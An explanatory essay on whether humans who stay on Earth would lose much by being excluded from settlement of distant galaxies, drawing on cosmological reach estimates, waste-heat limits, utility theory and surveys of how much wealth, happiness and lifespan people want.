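# Whether biological humans would want or need distant cosmic resources

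## What the question is and why it arises

Distant cosmic resources are the matter and energy of other stars and galaxies that probes from Earth could reach. Proposals for settling these stars and galaxies tend to rely on automated craft, AI systems or uploaded minds (human minds copied into computers) rather than human crews. Earth-bound people (humans who remain biological and live on or near Earth, by choice or because they cannot travel far) might therefore take no part. One argument is that they would lose very little, since a tiny fraction of what exists could meet their wants.

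Suppose a woman born this century lives for a thousand years in a biological body. She has a house, a garden, friends and work she likes, and she doesn't want to leave. When she is thirty, other people send automated craft towards other galaxies at half the speed of light and divide the destinations among themselves, leaving her none. By the time she dies, the craft have travelled 485 light years and are still well inside the Milky Way, since galaxies typically lie millions of light years apart. The machines settle one galaxy after another long after her death. What has she lost by having no share in those galaxies?

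A person living comfortably on one small planet would lose no comfort by not owning distant galaxies. But she might have wanted to sell a galaxy or have a say in what fills it. She may also have children who grow restless, or doubt that those who own the rest of the universe will treat her planet kindly. People disagree about whether any of these losses is large.

### How much there is

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) estimate that self-replicating probes could reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. They estimate that, if no other civilisation interferes, those stars could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives over the remaining lifespan of the universe.

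Simple arithmetic gives a figure of that size. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced in the post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom supposes that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on or make habitable. He also supposes that each of these planets holds a billion people for a billion years, and that each person lives for a century. That gives 10¹⁶ lives per planet and, with 10²⁰ stars, 10³⁵ lives in all. On these assumptions, a single planet like Earth accounts for one part in 10¹⁹ of the total.

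*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) starts from a physical limit instead of a probe design. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls everything within that distance the affectable universe. It contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Divided equally among the little over eight billion people alive, that is roughly two galaxies each. Even the lowest count from Bostrom and his co-authors would give each person more than a hundred million stars. Dividing the stars by present wealth would be far less equal, but *If the stars were given out today* estimates that people with less than $10,000 would still average about 3 per cent of a Milky Way's worth of stars.

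Ord's star count is at least ten times that of Bostrom and colleagues. They took their range from Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which calculates how far a probe would get if a launcher fired it once and it then coasted. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a modest difference in a probe's speed makes a large difference to the number of galaxies it can reach.

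| What leaves Earth | Distance reached (billion light years) | Galaxies within reach | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting probe, 50% of light speed at launch | 4.0 | 116 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| Coasting probe, 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| Coasting probe, 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| Light | 16.5 | about 20 billion | Ord |

Launch speed explains only part of the gap. A craft that kept moving at half the speed of light would travel half as far as light and so reach an eighth of the affectable universe, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. The half-speed probe in the table reaches only 116 million. Cosmic expansion slows anything that coasts, which roughly halves the distance. Armstrong and Sandberg also counted only "bright" galaxies, at less than half the density Ord assumed.

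Both counts rest on the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density. That assumption looks less safe than it did when Ord wrote. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, finds that three years of data from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies, favour a departure from the standard model when combined with measurements of the cosmic microwave background. In one simple model he fits to the data, the expansion probably reverses eventually and the universe collapses. But the uneven distribution of matter might explain the DESI result even if dark energy is constant. Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026), in *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, simulated 20 observers in a universe with constant dark energy, and this unevenness led one of them to infer values consistent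 with DESI's.

If the expansion of the universe does stop accelerating, Ord's limit will no longer apply, and probes might reach more galaxies or have less time to reach them. This hardly matters for the woman with the garden, because even if the number of reachable galaxies fell a billionfold, twenty would remain.

### Why machines may go without people

A ship carrying human couples, life support and an onboard factory could count as a self-replicating probe. Armstrong and Sandberg consider this design but set it aside because it would weigh thousands of tons, accelerate poorly and bring social problems. They assume instead a 30-gram replicator that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds what it needs from local material. Launching such devices at every galaxy within reach would take at most the energy the Sun gives off in six hours. With a 500-ton replicator, which is still lighter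 than the crewed ship, the same programme would take the Sun's whole output for 750 to 11,400 years. Weight is therefore a strong reason not to send people. Travel time is another, because a craft must survive for millions of years between groups of galaxies, and Ord thinks such journeys would be "particularly difficult" for biological humans.

Space settlement could begin even if most people on Earth were indifferent to it. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that as a civilisation's energy supply grows, smaller and smaller groups become able to launch the project alone. They name utilitarians who want to spread value across the universe, space enthusiasts and some religious groups. Others might leave to escape a dominant power, which might send probes ahead just to stop them.

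There is no physical need to hurry, though. Each year of waiting puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total, and on Ord's figures a delay of a million years would forfeit about 0.02 per cent. The speed of light is therefore a poor reason to leave Earth-bound people out of the decision.

### Wants, exclusion and worth

A satiable preference can be almost completely satisfied with a finite amount of resources. A few litres of water a day satisfy thirst, for example, and owning a lake would not satisfy it any better. With a linear preference, twice the resources are always twice as good. Someone who gives to a food bank may value the thousandth meal as much as the first. On Earth, that donor would eventually run out of hungry people to feed, but someone who wanted as many happy lives as possible to exist could always use more galaxies. Many preferences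 fall between these two types, with each addition worth less than the last but still worth something.

The same person can have both kinds of want. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on how the cosmos might be divided among different values, proposes testing this by introspection. Learning that the universe is ten times larger than expected brings no joy to the part of a person that likes weekend parties, but it would mean ten times as many resources for their wish to maximise total wellbeing. The essay concedes that introspection about something so remote may mislead, and people facing a real decision about galaxies might find that they wanted more than they had supposed.

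Exclusion can mean not travelling, not owning, or having no say, and people are often excluded in some of these ways but not others. A mining company's shareholders may never visit the mine, its miners may own no shares, and people who live down the valley may neither work there nor own any of it but still have a vote on whether it opens. Earth-bound people by definition do not travel far, so the open questions are whether they own anything out there and whether they have a say in it.

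A resource's use value is what it gives its holder directly, its exchange value is what others would give for it, and control is the power to decide what happens to it. If a man inherits a forest on another continent and has no need of timber or of walks in the woods, the forest has no use value to him. It could still have exchange value, because a logging company might pay him well for it. He also has control for as long as he keeps it. He can refuse to let anyone cut down the trees, which may matter more to him than the money would.

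### The argument and where it is open to attack

With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earth-bound people use only a tiny fraction of the resources within reach.
2. Their wants are satiable, so that fraction satisfies them almost completely.
3. What they cannot use is worth nothing to them.
4. So exclusion from distant cosmic resources costs them little.

*Stratified Utopia* proposes giving resources near Earth to "mundane" values, such as raising children or being admired by one's peers, and distant galaxies to "exotic" ones, such as maximising wellbeing. Each side would then get about 99 per cent of what it wants. The essay puts the chance of such an outcome at only about 5 per cent, and one objection it raises is that grabbing almost all the stars "isn't nice".

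Bostrom and colleagues also think that many values are "resource-satiable", but they argue that this makes it especially important that the share devoted to such values is never zero, since a minute share of a vast economy would satisfy them. Premises 1 and 2 therefore support a guaranteed minimum at least as well as they support indifference to exclusion. The conclusion also depends on that minimum, because someone who wants only a garden still loses a great deal if she loses it.

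Premise 1 is the least controversial, but it proves little alone, since poor people also use few resources. It can be challenged if technology provides new ways to turn matter and energy into good lives on Earth. Bostrom and colleagues expect great improvements in health, lifespan and the richness of experience, and these may require resources. Whether they could ever require more than a tiny fraction of the affectable universe depends on physical quantities.

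Some wants count against premise 2 because more resources keep serving them. Some Earth-bound people have linear preferences about what happens far away, and want more flourishing to exist whether or not they will ever see it. It is uncertain how common such preferences are. The essay *Cosmic NIMBYs and the repugnant conclusion* suggests that most people feel the importance of a large future less strongly than the importance of high average welfare, but this is an appeal to intuition and fairly weak evidence. Positional goods also count against the premise. Their worth depends on having more of them than others have, as with the largest house in the village, so if people start competing over how many galaxies they own, no fixed amount will be enough.

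The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which physics partly supports. Ord calculates that a traveller could reach a galaxy and return only if it now lies within about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the affectable universe. That smaller sphere holds only about 2 billion galaxies. No cargo or message sent on arrival could ever get back to Earth from the other nine-tenths of affectable galaxies. Those galaxies therefore have almost no use value to someone who stays at home, unless she cares about what happens there for its own sake.

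This limit does not apply to exchange value, because she can sell a claim to her galaxy before any probe leaves. The objection that someone else would pay for the galaxy therefore challenges premise 3 directly, whatever one thinks of schemes for dividing galaxies up. An appeal to descendants also challenges premise 3, though less obviously. A parent with no use for a distant star may still value a child's freedom to go there, and premises 1 and 2 do not cover the child, who may not stay Earth-bound.

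Worries about Earth's security bear on premise 3 because they may give people a reason to want control over distant resources. Bostrom and colleagues, however, think that most people's appetite for power fades quickly as they gain more of it, as their appetite for wealth does. They think most people would rather be certain of power over their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of power over ten people's lives. That makes the wish for control look satiable too. But a person's power over their own life is only as secure as stronger neighbours allow it to be. If a stake in distant resources restrains those neighbours, it is worth having even for someone who would otherwise leave it unused.

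Someone could accept all three premises and still object that settling the cosmos without asking is illegitimate. A stranger who lets himself into an empty house, sits there for an hour and disturbs nothing leaves the owner no worse off, but he still wrongs her. Those who settle the cosmos without asking might likewise owe Earth-bound people a say, even if the conclusion about what those people would lose is true. Bostrom and colleagues describe a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the risk when others build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. They argue that fairness requires giving her a share of the benefits too if things turn out well. Her claim rests on the danger to which others exposed her, so it would be no weaker if she didn't know what to do with a galaxy.

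## How much Earth-bound people could use, and what the rest would be worth to them

Energy is the simplest measure for testing whether Earth-bound people use only a tiny fraction of the resources within reach. They can melt and reuse steel many times, but energy can't do useful work once it has turned into low-grade heat. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026) gives the sunlight Earth intercepts as about 173,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). The Sun's total output is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of it.

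### A generous energy budget

World energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of about 19 terawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts (kW) per person. If ten billion people each used 100 kW, more than forty times today's average, they would need 10¹⁵ watts in total. This is less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that Earth intercepts, and the Sun's full output could supply about 380 billion populations of that size.

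A hundred kilowatts would probably also do more than it does now. In a foreword to the Energy Institute review, the think tank Ember notes that two-thirds of today's energy supply is wasted as heat, and that an electric car uses less than a third as much energy as a petrol car.

With a larger allowance, most of the energy might go to machines. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If computers could do the same work for the same power, someone with a megawatt (a million watts) could run 50,000 brains' worth of machine labour day and night. At $100 an hour, the wage of a well-paid American professional, that labour would cost about $44 billion a year. A megawatt for each of ten billion people comes to 10¹⁶ watts, only about 6 per cent of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. The labour estimate assumes that computers become much more efficient, which is physically possible because brains already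 achieve that efficiency.

A share of the Sun would be far larger. The forum post *Splitting the Sun Equally* (2026) explores a law entitling each person to one nine-billionth of the Sun's output, about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, or a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. One commenter thinks that using a share of roughly this size for personal consumption would bring "absurd luxury and hedonism". The owner could not use it on Earth, though, because that would make the planet too hot.

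### Why heat is the nearer limit

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts present waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface. The Environmental Change Institute at Oxford, summarising a study that its associate director co-wrote, says this heat contributes around 3 per cent of the current rate of warming, though the effect is short-lived compared with that of greenhouse gases.

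To estimate what more waste heat would do, Balbi and Lingam start from the fact that a planet at a steady temperature must radiate as much energy as it takes in. Since the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, the warming is

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^¼ − 1]

Here T₀ is the present average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (about 0.3). The formula gives these results for energy that would not otherwise have reached Earth's surface as heat, such as nuclear power or power beamed down from space:

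| Energy released on Earth | Total (watts) | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| Ten billion people, 100 kW each | 10¹⁵ | 2 | 0.6 °C |
| Ten billion people, 1 megawatt each | 10¹⁶ | 20 | 6 °C |
| One person's nine-billionth of the Sun | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 80 | over 20 °C |

These figures are probably too low. Balbi and Lingam treat the formula's results as underestimates because it leaves out the atmospheric changes that warming causes. For comparison, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, find that human influence on the climate since 1750 had reached 3.10 watts per square metre by 2025, and that human-caused warming had reached 1.37 °C. At that ratio, 2 watts per square metre would cause about 0.9 °C of warming, and more once the oceans had finished warming.

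At 100 kW per person, the heat would therefore be manageable, but at a megawatt each it would be dangerous. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of about 6 °C could collapse global biodiversity. At a rise of around 42 °C, Earth might start losing its oceans to space. By their formula, ten billion people would reach that point at roughly 9 megawatts each, when they were using about one four-billionth of the Sun's output. So heat would limit energy use on Earth long before people needed all of the Sun's output, or any energy from other stars.

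Engineering could raise the limit somewhat. Most of the sunlight that lands on Earth turns into heat anyway, so solar panels add only the heat from light that Earth would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add heat equal to about 30 per cent of the power they produced. By the same reasoning, panels that turned half the light into power would add about 60 per cent. People could also block some sunlight. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) describes a scheme to put millions of small sunshades between Earth and the Sun, which would block 1.8 per cent of sunlight, or about 6 watts per square metre. Earth would have absorbed about 4 of those 6 watts, so the scheme would cancel twice the waste heat of the 100-kW world.

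The heat limit applies only to energy used on Earth, so people could also do energy-hungry work elsewhere. A computer in orbit around the Sun could design a medicine and send back only the recipe, which would add almost no heat to Earth. For work done much further away, the limit is time. The woman with the garden has 970 years left to live when the craft sets out at half the speed of light. It can travel at most about 323 light years if a message sent on arrival is to reach her before she dies. If she had a million years left, the distance would be about 330,000 light years, which takes in the Milky Way and some of its small satellite galaxies but no other large galaxy.

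### How long Earth lasts

A population that stayed on Earth for a billion years, using 10¹⁵ watts, would consume as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 23 hours. The slow brightening of the Sun would be a greater problem for them than energy supply.

Plants need carbon dioxide, which rainwater removes from the air by reacting with rock. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses a three-dimensional climate model to examine two extreme ways this process might respond as the Sun brightens. In one, the process speeds up enough to hold the temperature steady, but carbon dioxide falls until plants starve. That happens in 1.35 billion years by the usual threshold, or 1.84 billion if plants such as cacti can survive on a tenth as much carbon dioxide. In the other, carbon dioxide stays constant, and the heat kills most land plants after 1.68 billion years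 and all of them after 1.87 billion.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf acknowledge that in a different climate model the oceans start to boil away after only about 1.1 billion years. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (2025) finds that life on land probably has at least another billion years, although large enough swings in the release of carbon dioxide from Earth's interior could end it sooner. A billion years is a reasonable round figure for how long Earth will stay habitable if nobody intervenes.

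People who wanted to stay longer would have several options, none of which requires another galaxy:

- They could move Earth outwards. *Astronomical engineering* estimates that widening Earth's orbit by half would take 8.7 × 10³² joules, which is about 26 days of the Sun's output, and that a gradual move could give life on the surface up to five billion more years. An asteroid passing repeatedly between Jupiter and Earth could transfer the energy from one orbit to the other.
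- They could remove gas from the Sun so that it burns more slowly. In Harry's simulation, Earth then stays in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.
- They could replace the Sun. Harry calculates that the fusion fuel in the solar system's giant planets could light Earth as brightly as now for 9.1 quadrillion years.

All of these schemes are speculative, and some are frightening. Harry's replacement for the Sun requires a giant shade to block the old one, and he accepts that life on Earth would die within hours if the shade failed. Keeping Earth habitable could also take far more energy than its inhabitants use. Removing gas from the Sun, for example, would take about 1 per cent of the Sun's output, nearly four billion times what the 100-kW population consumes.

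So Earth-bound people with very long plans have a reason to want a secure claim to the Sun and perhaps to Jupiter, especially if someone more powerful might otherwise take their sunlight. They could move to another star instead, though Harry thinks a planet as suitable as Earth would be hard to find and moving a large population there might be infeasible. In either case, they would physically need about one star.

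### How fast wants would have to level off

The physical budget supports the first premise. The second, that this fraction satisfies people almost completely, depends on how quickly additional resources lose their value to them. Economists often describe this with a utility function, a formula that assigns a higher number to an outcome the more a person prefers it. One standard family has constant relative risk aversion:

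u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = ln c when γ = 1

Here c is consumption, and the exponent γ (gamma) sets how fast returns diminish. Each time consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. If γ is 0, every dollar is worth the same. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if γ is 2, a quarter as much.

With an exponent of 2, the formula becomes −1/c. If present consumption is 1, present utility is −1. Utility rises with consumption but never passes zero. A hundredfold rise in consumption brings utility to −0.01, which is 99 per cent of the way from −1 to the upper bound of zero. All the galaxies in the universe could add only the remaining 1 per cent. Someone with this utility function would therefore lose very little by being excluded from distant resources once she has a hundred times what people have now.

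With an exponent of 1, utility is logarithmic. It still has diminishing returns, but it has no upper bound, because each tenfold rise in resources adds the same amount. A hundredfold rise is two such steps, while a rise by a factor of 10²⁰, the upper end of Bostrom and colleagues' count of reachable stars, is twenty. A person who stopped at a hundredfold would therefore miss nine-tenths of the possible gain.

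| Exponent | Upper bound? | Share of the gain from a 10²⁰-fold rise that a hundredfold rise provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | No | about 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.5 | No | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 (logarithmic) | No | 10% |
| 1.1 | Yes | 37% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 90% |
| 2 | Yes | 99% |
| 3 | Yes | 99.99% |

A gamble shows what these percentages mean in practice. Suppose a person who already has a hundred times present consumption is offered a bet that would raise it to 10²⁰ times the present level if she wins and return her to the present level if she loses. With logarithmic utility she should accept if her chance of winning is better than 10 per cent, but with an exponent of 2 it would have to be better than 99 per cent. Many people would probably find it reckless to accept at just over 10 per cent, at least if only their own comfort were at stake. If so, their utility levels off faster than a logarithm, though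 this is a guess about how people would bet, and surveys would be better evidence.

The argument therefore requires more than diminishing returns. Utility must be bounded, or nearly so, and people must be able to get close to the bound with what they have at home. With an exponent of 1.1, utility is bounded, but a hundredfold rise covers only 37 per cent of the distance to the bound.

### Which exponent is right

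Economists commonly use exponents between about 1 and 2 in cost–benefit work, and estimates drawn from financial markets can be much higher. The choice within this range may not matter much for a tax or a flood barrier. It matters much more here, because a hundredfold rise provides a tenth of the cosmic gain if the exponent is 1 and almost all of it if the exponent is 2.

Ordinary evidence also makes it hard to tell which exponent is right. If someone's income doubles, a further dollar is worth 50 per cent of what it was if the exponent is 1, and 47 per cent if it is 1.1. That difference would be hard to detect in people's choices about insurance, savings or working hours. Over twenty factors of ten, however, a person with an exponent of 1 would miss most of the possible gain, while a person with an exponent of 1.1 has an upper limit and can reach 99 per cent of it.

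A more basic reason for doubt is that economists observe only choices between incomes that people actually have or might have. They assume a constant exponent largely because it makes the mathematics easy, and nothing guarantees that it stays constant beyond the observed range. It might rise because a person has only so many hours to enjoy things, or fall if great wealth brought new kinds of goods that no amount of money can buy today, such as a much longer life. Different methods of estimating the exponent may also measure different things, since someone's dislike of risk need not match how quickly she tires of extra comfort.

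The heat limit removes part of the problem. A rise from 2.3 kW to a megawatt per person is about 430-fold, and even a rise to the 9 megawatts that would endanger the oceans is less than 4,000-fold. If people's consumption on Earth grows roughly in line with the energy they release there, none of them can consume 10²⁰ times as much, whatever they own. Excluding them from distant resources would then not deprive them of the logarithmic gain beyond that limit. The choice of exponent still matters for anything distant resources can do for a person without being used on Earth, such as running computation elsewhere or satisfying wants about what happens far away, which may be linear.

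### The cornucopia argument

Under the heading "Cornucopia", Bostrom and colleagues suppose that superintelligent AI makes the world economy so large that 5 per cent of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year and also provide futuristic healthcare, entertainment and other services. The economy would have to be 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, depending on how one compares prices between countries, which is about six doublings. Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about two centuries. Bostrom and colleagues expect advanced AI to shorten this a great deal, and cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the economy might double every year or even every month.

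They argue that generosity becomes cheap as wealth grows. A poor state that gives away 0.1 per cent of its income makes little difference to anyone, but an extremely rich one could give the whole world an excellent quality of life with the same percentage. They also argue that a planner who cares a little about animal welfare and a lot about affordable meat may allow factory farming in a poor economy, but will discourage it once the economy is rich enough.

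This abundance would not depend on distant stars. Over the past 75 years, the world economy grew 14-fold while energy demand grew six-fold, according to the Energy Institute. If that relation held, an economy 64 times the size of today's would use about 17 times as much energy and release around 0.6 watts of heat per square metre, which Earth could probably bear.

The argument gives weaker support to the claim that people would not miss the rest. Bostrom and colleagues write that a small fraction of output could "nearly max out" many values with diminishing returns, but only "over reasonable expenditure brackets". Average output per person in 2017 was about $11,000 at market prices. With an exponent of 2, rising from there to the guaranteed $40,000 covers 73 per cent of the distance to the upper bound on utility, while rising to $800,000, an equal share of the whole enlarged economy, covers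 99 per cent. With logarithmic utility, the $40,000 provides only about 30 per cent of the gain from an equal share. The free healthcare and other services would improve these figures, perhaps by a lot. The income guarantee is a very good minimum, but whether it is nearly as good as an equal share depends again on the exponent.

### Non-satiation and the limits of value

Textbook economics usually assumes non-satiation, meaning that people always prefer more to less, which might seem to rule out satiable wants. A weaker and more common version, local non-satiation, holds only that for any collection of goods there is a slightly different one the person would like better. Economists need some such assumption to show, for example, that consumers spend their whole budget.

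Neither version of non-satiation conflicts with the kind of satiable preference the argument needs, because non-satiation requires only that a person prefer more, however weakly. For example, if her utility is −1/c, where c is her consumption, she always prefers more, but after a hundredfold rise in consumption she has almost nothing left to gain.

The assumption of non-satiation, that more of a good is always better, also fails at large enough quantities. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, use the example of blueberries. More blueberries are better for a while, but at some volume they become absurd and then a nuisance. Sandberg and Manheim regard non-satiation as a useful description of ordinary choices that economists should not extend to the distant future.

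Sandberg and Manheim argue mainly against the idea that economic growth can go on forever. At 2 per cent a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years. In that time people could reach at most the Milky Way and its surroundings. Sandberg and Manheim imagine turning all the galaxy's mass into plutonium, which would be worth $1.5 × 10⁴⁹ at the 2007 price of $5.24 per milligram. That would be a return of less than 0.1 per cent a year on everything humanity could invest now. The return is still below 0.1 per cent if the mass is instead turned into human beings who each produce $1 million of value a year. Since nothing travels faster than light, the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually overtakes it.

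Even galaxies would not satisfy Earth-bound people who wanted constant growth. World energy use rose by 1.7 per cent in 2025. At that rate it would equal the Sun's whole output in about 1,800 years. If distance were no obstacle, about 3,100 years later it would equal the output of 10²³ Sun-like stars, Ord's highest count for the affectable universe. People who needed such growth to be content would therefore reach that limit in about 4,900 years.

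Sandberg and Manheim also argue that value of every kind is finite, at least for decisions in a universe that obeys physics as currently understood. A finite region can hold only so much matter and so many arrangements of it, and the beings who value those arrangements are physical too. They apply this even to someone who ranks one thing above any quantity of another. Suppose the woman with the garden would not give it up for any number of galaxies. With 20 billion galaxies in existence, one can represent her ranking by counting each galaxy as 1 and the garden as 20 billion and one. She still prefers more galaxies to fewer, provided she keeps the garden.

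If Sandberg and Manheim are right, everyone's utility has an upper limit, but this barely supports the claim that people would lose little by being excluded from distant resources. That claim holds only if people can nearly reach their limit on Earth, and the limit Sandberg and Manheim establish is close to the most that physics allows. A person who wanted as much happiness as possible to exist would also have a finite maximum, but half the galaxies might get her only halfway to it.

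## Evidence on how much people want

Psychologists have asked people how much money, happiness or lifespan they would choose if they could have any amount. The answers suggest that most people want limited amounts for themselves. Research on income and happiness complicates this, because much of it finds no point at which happiness stops rising with income.

### A lottery with a $100 billion prize

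Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people from 42 community samples in 33 countries how much money they wanted in their "absolutely ideal life". Each participant chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries, with prizes rising in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. The researchers told participants that every lottery offered the same chance of winning. Bain explains in ZME Science's *How much money do you need for an ideal life?* that people might otherwise have thought about the long hours, risky investments or crime it can take to get rich.

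In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some, such as India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. The share who chose $100 billion ranged from 8 to 39 per cent across countries. Bain, in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, puts the overall share at under 25 per cent. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, fell to a small number at $1 billion, then rose again at $100 billion. Most participants seem to have had a sum in mind, while a separate group wanted as much as they could get.

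In the first of two rounds of Bain and Bongiorno's survey, 32 per cent of Americans chose the top prize, compared with 8 per cent of Chinese participants. In the second, Indonesia had the highest share, at 39 per cent, and Russia had the lowest. Americans also wanted more in general. Most wanted at least €95 million (roughly $100 million), according to *So you want to be very rich?* from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

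People who chose $100 billion tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people accept inequality more readily and place more importance on the group, although the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* notes that China does not fit this pattern. Gender, education and social class made no meaningful difference. A country's level of economic development didn't either, which is some evidence that wants do not simply grow with wealth.

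Someone who always preferred more money, even slightly, would have chosen $100 billion, since she could give away whatever she didn't want. People who chose $10 million turned down free money, while the argument about distant resources requires only that more would add very little. But they may have had reasons other than being satisfied. Some may have feared kidnappers or envious relatives, thought such fortunes unfair, or taken the question to be about what they needed. A person who would hate to be the only billionaire in her village might feel differently about owning a galaxy if everyone received one.

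The choice was also hypothetical, and the prizes were worth only what money can buy today. Ten million dollars can buy a fine house and good doctors, but no amount of money can buy five hundred extra years of health. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* reports a calculation that $1 million comes to $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who lives to 78. At that rate, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. The woman with the garden, who has 970 years left at thirty, would get about $10,300 a year from $10 million, before interest. People who expected to live that long would probably choose larger prizes.

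An economy on Earth might supply even $250,000 a year per person. That is less than a third of the $800,000 that would be an equal share of the enlarged economy Bostrom and colleagues imagine, but more than six times the $40,000 they would guarantee to everyone. Their guarantee would cover the yearly spending of someone who chose $1 million but not of someone who chose $10 million.

### Whether new wants replace old ones

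A woman who is content with $10 million today might want $20 million once she had the $10 million. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that people's wants grow as they get more. He used an American survey from between 1975 and 1991 that asked people which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The list included a holiday home, a second car, travel and nice clothes. Easterlin concluded that as people's incomes rose, they kept wanting about two more of these goods than they had.

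In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the survey using all 11,865 participants, whereas Easterlin had used selected groups. About a third had no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Bain adds that only about half wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. He also reports that an economics journal rejected the reanalysis, and that its editor told him very few economists believe in "literal non-satiation" anyway.

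The reanalysis counts against the idea that everyone's wants always exceed their means. But a list of ten goods cannot show how people would respond to new kinds of goods. Richer people already own more of the listed goods, so they have fewer left to want, and someone who owned all ten would count as satisfied even if she wanted a yacht. The share of people who wanted wealth also rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so wants can grow within a generation.

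### Ideal levels of health, happiness and long life

Money is mostly a means to other things. *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) asked people to choose their ideal levels of health, happiness, pleasure, freedom and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. It surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then another 5,650 in 27. Average answers mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten chose it for happiness.

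The top of the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". Someone who would want to grieve for a dead friend had a reason to choose a lower score, however much happiness she wanted. Her score might reflect the mixture of feelings she prefers and be a poor measure of how much happiness is enough. The questions about intelligence and lifespan avoid this problem because people could write in any number. In the first survey, the average ideal IQ was about 123, where 100 is the population average. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 years with a pill that gave eternal youth. Even with the pill, only 29.3 per cent wanted to live forever.

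Hornsey and colleagues expected people to set more moderate ideals in what they call holistic cultures, where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism has been the main influence. People in these cultures, they argue, tend to see good and bad experiences as connected and always changing. The results fitted this prediction:

| Ideal | Holistic cultures | Other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five scales, first survey | 74 | 80 |
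| Average of the five scales, second survey | 72 | 78 |
| IQ, first survey | 118 | 127 |
| IQ, second survey | 125 | 128 |
| Median lifespan with normal ageing, both surveys | 85 | 90 |
| Median lifespan with eternal youth, both surveys | 100 | 150 |

People in some cultures avoid the ends of any scale, but that habit cannot explain the gap in ideal lifespans, because participants wrote in their own numbers. Some countries were far from the typical answer, such as Spain and Peru, where the median ideal lifespan with eternal youth was 500 years in the second survey.

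Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, also find large cultural differences. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) In Germany, 86 per cent of participants thought the ideal was to be at least "very happy", while in Bhutan 81.5 per cent set the ideal lower. If people learn from their culture how much to want, Earth-bound people a million years from now may want much more or much less than anyone does today.

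People may also change their minds as they approach a limit they once chose. Someone who says at thirty that she would like to live to 120 might feel differently at 119 if her body were still young and she had friends around her. If she asked for another decade each time, her wish for life would never end, but each request would be small, and resources from another galaxy would not help her meet it.

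### Whether happiness levels off as income rises

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. Their data were more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked Americans whether they had felt emotions such as happiness, worry and sadness during much of the previous day. Jebb and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, found similar limits in data from more than 1.7 million people. Gallup, which interviewed them in 164 countries, puts the limits at $60,000 for positive feelings, $75,000 for negative ones and $95,000 for people's overall evaluation of their lives. If these limits are real, an economy several times richer than today's could give everyone these incomes without using anything beyond the solar system.

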